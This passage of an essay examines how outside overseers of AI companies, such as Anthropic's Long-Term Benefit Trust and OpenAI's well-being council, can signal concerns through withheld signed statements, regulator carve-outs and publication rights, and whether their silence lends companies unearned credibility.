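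An overseer can warn the public by withholding a regular signed statement. Every three months, each overseer might sign a public sentence such as "I have received the safety information I asked for, and I know of no serious risk that the company has concealed." An overseer who no longer believed it would not sign. Internet companies have used the same device, known as a warrant canary, to hint at secret government orders. In 2016, Reddit's annual transparency report omitted the previous year's statement that the company had never received a secret national security request for information about its users. Readers noticed at once, but Reddit's chief executive would not confirm what the omission meant.

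A missing signature is stronger evidence of a serious problem when overseers rarely miss the deadline for innocent reasons. Of the 10,000 hypothetical companies in the discussion of resignations, 500 were hiding a serious problem. If 60% of the overseers at those 500 companies refused to sign, and 1% at the other 9,500 missed the deadline because of illness or carelessness, there would be 300 refusals and 95 lapses. A missing signature would then raise the estimated chance of a serious problem from 5% to about 76%. If 10% at the other 9,500 missed the deadline for innocent reasons, there would be 950 lapses and the estimate would be only 24%, the same as for an unexplained resignation. A company could therefore weaken the signal by being relaxed about deadlines.

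The sentence also has to be precise. METR's statements about redactions work in a similar way, since readers would notice if METR qualified one. But its reviewers decide which redactions are important enough to mention, and an overseer would likewise have to judge what counts as a serious risk. Her contract should also permit her to withhold her signature. Otherwise the company could argue that she revealed confidential information by deliberately withholding it.

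The clauses can work together. She could report the full result to a regulator at once, withhold her signature at the end of the quarter and publish a short account when the delay expired. If a company would accept only one clause, the carve-out for reports to regulators would be the best choice, because only that clause gets the complete evidence to someone who can act on it while the model is still in use.

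An overseer's right to publish lasts only as long as her post, unless the contract extends it. A company can protect an individual overseer by appointing her for a fixed term and agreeing not to remove her for exercising that right. Those terms wouldn't have preserved DeepMind Health's panel, which ended along with the division it reviewed. Its members would also have needed a promise that they could publish a final report.

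## Whether silent overseers give a company undeserved credibility

A company whose overseers have none of these freedoms can still name them in its announcements and tell legislators that independent experts watch over its work. Critics object that it gains trust it hasn't earned. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI companies point to their outside overseers as evidence that they behave responsibly.
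2. The public takes the overseers' silence to mean that they approve of what the company is doing.
3. Overseers with a duty of confidentiality would keep quiet whether they approved or not.

If all three are true, the overseers' silence reassures people even though the overseers would have stayed silent in any case. The argument applies even if nobody is lying and the company has nothing to hide, since outsiders can't tell such a company from one whose overseers are appalled.

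### How companies present their overseers

The first premise is easy to confirm. When Ben Bernanke joined the LTBT in July 2026, Anthropic called the trust "an independent body that works to hold Anthropic to its mission" and a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The announcement described Bernanke's career at length, including his Nobel Prize, but gave no example of a decision that the trustees had changed. Kahn reported that in October Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised the new trustee Chris Stubbs for following the evidence even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of his field. That is a good quality in a trustee, but the public may never learn whether Stubbs has needed it in overseeing Anthropic.

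Anthropic described the trust more carefully to investors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic stated in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. It also wrote that it intended the trust to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. The first five trustees, who included Christiano, fit that description better than the four in office when Anthropic filed, whose backgrounds were in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

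OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI by listing each member's post and field of research. As an example of their influence, it said that some members had helped it decide, before the council formally existed, which parental controls to build first and how to word the messages parents get when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI also promised to keep "sharing what comes out of this work".

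### Whether people read silence as approval

The second premise seems untested, as no published survey or experiment appears to have measured whether people trust Anthropic more because of the LTBT, or OpenAI more because of its council, let alone what they think of an overseer who never speaks publicly.

The nearest evidence comes from social media. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed American Facebook users decisions about posts and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more. So experts probably lend a company some credibility. However, these panels made the decisions themselves and participants could see the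 results, whereas the public usually sees neither what an AI company's advisers recommended nor what the company did about it.

People who follow AI companies closely are harder to reassure, and some of them complained for years about the LTBT's unpublished terms. Silent overseers are more likely to reassure a customer or legislator who knows only that a former Federal Reserve chair is involved.

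Some of the reassurance also comes from the appointment itself rather than the silence. Bernanke has a reputation to lose and presumably asked some hard questions before accepting. His acceptance is real evidence in the company's favour, but it becomes more out of date every month, and it depends on what Anthropic told him.

### Google's 2019 council and ethics washing

Membership of an oversight body can by itself look like an endorsement of the company. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as face recognition. Google encouraged the members to share general lessons from their work and planned to publish a summary of the discussions, so it did not ask for complete silence.

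More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one council member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. They argued that Google had endorsed her views by appointing her. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned within days, saying he didn't think the council was the right forum for his work. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended staying. She wrote on Twitter that she had challenged Google about its associations before, and that the company said it needed diversity to be convincing to society broadly. If that was Google's reasoning, it set up the council partly to gain credibility. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

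Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox had called a seat on the council "toothless". The seat was unpaid, and she doubted that anyone could understand everything Google was doing from four meetings a year. If she was right, members would have had little to report even with complete freedom to speak.

Academics call the use of ethical language and ethics bodies for appearances "ethics washing". In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner worried that companies were offering ethics as an alternative to law. His tests of whether an effort was serious included independent external oversight, which he did not require to be public, and openness about why the company had made its decisions. A company with silent overseers could therefore pass these two tests if it explained its decisions.

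The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of 52 experts who wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. He had worked on the group's "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. When the guidelines came out in April 2019 without them, he publicly called the process "ethics washing made in Europe". Readers could then compare his account with the official one, which they could not have done if he had been under a broad NDA.

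In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed that technology companies used ethics to defend self-regulation and to look better than they were. But she also criticised people who dismissed ethics itself as public relations. Her criticism is relevant here because a council can help its company's image and still give useful advice.

### The advice on ChatGPT's adult mode

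OpenAI's council gave such advice, and the public heard about it only by accident. On 14 October 2025, the day OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The company later postponed this "adult mode".

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plans, and the members unanimously objected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get round the restrictions. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued the work. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio,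 images or video* relayed that the company's age check at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time.

On 27 February, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI credited the council and a network of physicians with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. The same post dealt with lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health. Nothing in the post about the council was false, but it presented these experts as helping OpenAI protect vulnerable people without mentioning that they had all just opposed another of its products because they feared it would harm such people. The *Journal* published its report in March.

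This is good evidence for the third premise. For about two months, the council was as silent in public as it would have been if every member had loved the idea. The reason for the silence is less certain, because OpenAI hasn't published the members' agreements. The members may have been bound by contract, or may have thought they would have more influence in private.

The council's objection did eventually become public. If people usually leak a council's serious objections, a long silence is some evidence that it has none. But outsiders cannot count the objections that never leaked, and this one came out only after OpenAI had cited the council in its favour.

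It is hard to tell how much the advice achieved. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* linked the delay to both the advisers' warnings and the age check, and reported that OpenAI was still exploring the feature. An age check that let through one minor in eight might have delayed the launch even without the psychologists' advice. The council had eight members at the time of the dispute, but OpenAI's page listed six by June. OpenAI gave no reason there for the change, which may have been unrelated to adult mode.

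### When Ben & Jerry's directors spoke out

An overseer may also keep quiet because she expects a public fight to go badly. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) compared OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. All three gave "self-appointed mission guardians" the power to override investors for a social purpose, and the researchers found no other companies that had done so.

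When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and protected the brand's social mission. According to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private for two decades, so their public silence did not mean they agreed.

In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because it no longer wanted its ice cream sold in the occupied Palestinian territories. Supporters of Israel organised boycotts, and several US states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. (Some of that fall had other causes, including an unpopular bid for a healthcare business in early 2022.)

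The directors didn't get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories. In March 2024 it announced plans to separate its whole ice cream division (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). Fried sees the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman.

Overseers of AI companies could reasonably conclude from these cases that they should choose carefully which disputes to have with a company. But in both cases, the overseers made a decision that the company could reverse. Unilever could hand back a licence and OpenAI could rehire its chief executive, but a company can't undo the public disclosure of a failed pathogen test. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the risks of overruling investors than about the risks of informing the public. It also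 rests on only three companies, one of which hasn't yet had a comparable dispute.

### How much power the LTBT has

Silence would matter less if overseers could stop a dangerous release themselves. People who know that the LTBT's trustees can replace most of Anthropic's board have some reason to feel safer, even if they never hear from a trustee, as long as the trustees could use that power in practice.

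In 2024, AI Lab Watch doubted Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because stockholders could change it. It later obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and described the voting thresholds for such a change in a follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter contained nothing alarming, which was mildly reassuring, but the original concerns remained in some form.

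Anthropic has answered some of these doubts. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told *Time* magazine in 2024 that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not help form the majority needed to rewrite the trust's rules. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a structure in which their shares still carry almost no votes. Anthropic has also defended the stockholders' power as a failsafe for an experiment. This is fair, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise entrench a bad choice indefinitely.

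Fried considers the failsafe an advantage over OpenAI's structure. He told Gioino that trustees who don't want to be thrown out will back off if investors really dislike their plans. That may well make the company easier to run, but it makes the trustees' silence harder to interpret. If they objected to a release but gave way to resistance, the public would see the same thing as if they had never objected.

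Since the stock market listing, the trustees have had more to fear from the founders, who now hold most of the general vote, than from outside investors. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

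The trust has also been slow to use its power to elect directors. Jay Kreps, a director it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and loops noted that his seat was still empty in early October. The trustees may have been searching carefully for the right person.

Still, Anthropic gave up real control when it created the trust. Fried pointed out that managers now need the agreement of the trust or its directors, which can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati adopted nothing similar when they left OpenAI and founded their own companies. If appointing overseers with real powers were an easy way to gain credibility, more founders would probably do it. An advisory council constrains a company much less, so the charge of unearned credibility applies more strongly to councils than to the trust.

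### Influence the public can't see

Defenders of quiet oversight can fairly reply that much of its effect is invisible. A manager who expects OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to read the pathogen test may strengthen the filter before the committee meets. If the committee halts a release, the public may notice only that a model came out late. A committee that never publicly objects could be very effective or inattentive. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is really hard to know how well such companies are governed, because they don't have to make much public.

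Most critics would accept that silent overseers may be doing a good job, but that possibility gives outsiders no reason to believe that any particular overseer is. A company that wants credit for an overseer's influence has to offer some evidence of it, as OpenAI did with its parental controls. If the company publishes only the advice it followed, though, readers will get a flattering picture.

Honest companies also need confidentiality, for reasons such as protecting dangerous technical details and allowing frank discussion, so an NDA is not a sign of bad faith. But OpenAI could still have published a short account of the adult mode dispute, saying that the council unanimously opposed the feature because of concerns about dependency and access by minors, and explaining why the company was continuing anyway. This would not have helped attackers or required OpenAI to reveal which member said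 what.

An honest company has the most to gain from this kind of openness, because a company with something to hide would risk more by copying it. A company's failure to offer it is only weak evidence that it has something to hide, since lawyers often use a standard NDA without considering its effect on an overseer's credibility.

### When an overseer's silence is evidence

An overseer's silence is evidence that things are going well only if she would probably have spoken up if they had been going badly. To do that, she has to know about the problem. Axon's ethics board was silent about Taser drones in schools until the company told it about the plan, and the Oversight Board couldn't object to the scale of Facebook's cross-check system while Facebook was keeping the facts from it.

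An overseer also has to be free to speak, and the public has to know that she is. Even if the contracts of OpenAI's council members give them wide freedom to speak, people who haven't seen those contracts can't know that. Outsiders can at least read Anthropic's trust agreement now.

Freedom to speak publicly is of little use to an overseer who has strong reasons to stay silent. A trustee may want another term, and an academic adviser may want to keep her access to research data. Even overseers whose positions are secure may prefer to persuade the company in private. Ben & Jerry's independent directors kept their disputes with Unilever private for two decades, although Unilever couldn't easily remove them.

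The best way to judge whether overseers would speak out is to check whether they have done so before. DeepMind Health's reviewers were willing to criticise the company in print, so when they found no breach of its agreement with the Royal Free hospital, a reader could reasonably give the company some credit, but only a little, because the hospital had still broken the law.

Even a well-informed and outspoken overseer can vouch only for what she reviews. If a psychologist on OpenAI's council is free to criticise how ChatGPT talks to teenagers and never does, parents can take some comfort from her silence, but it isn't evidence about whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen.
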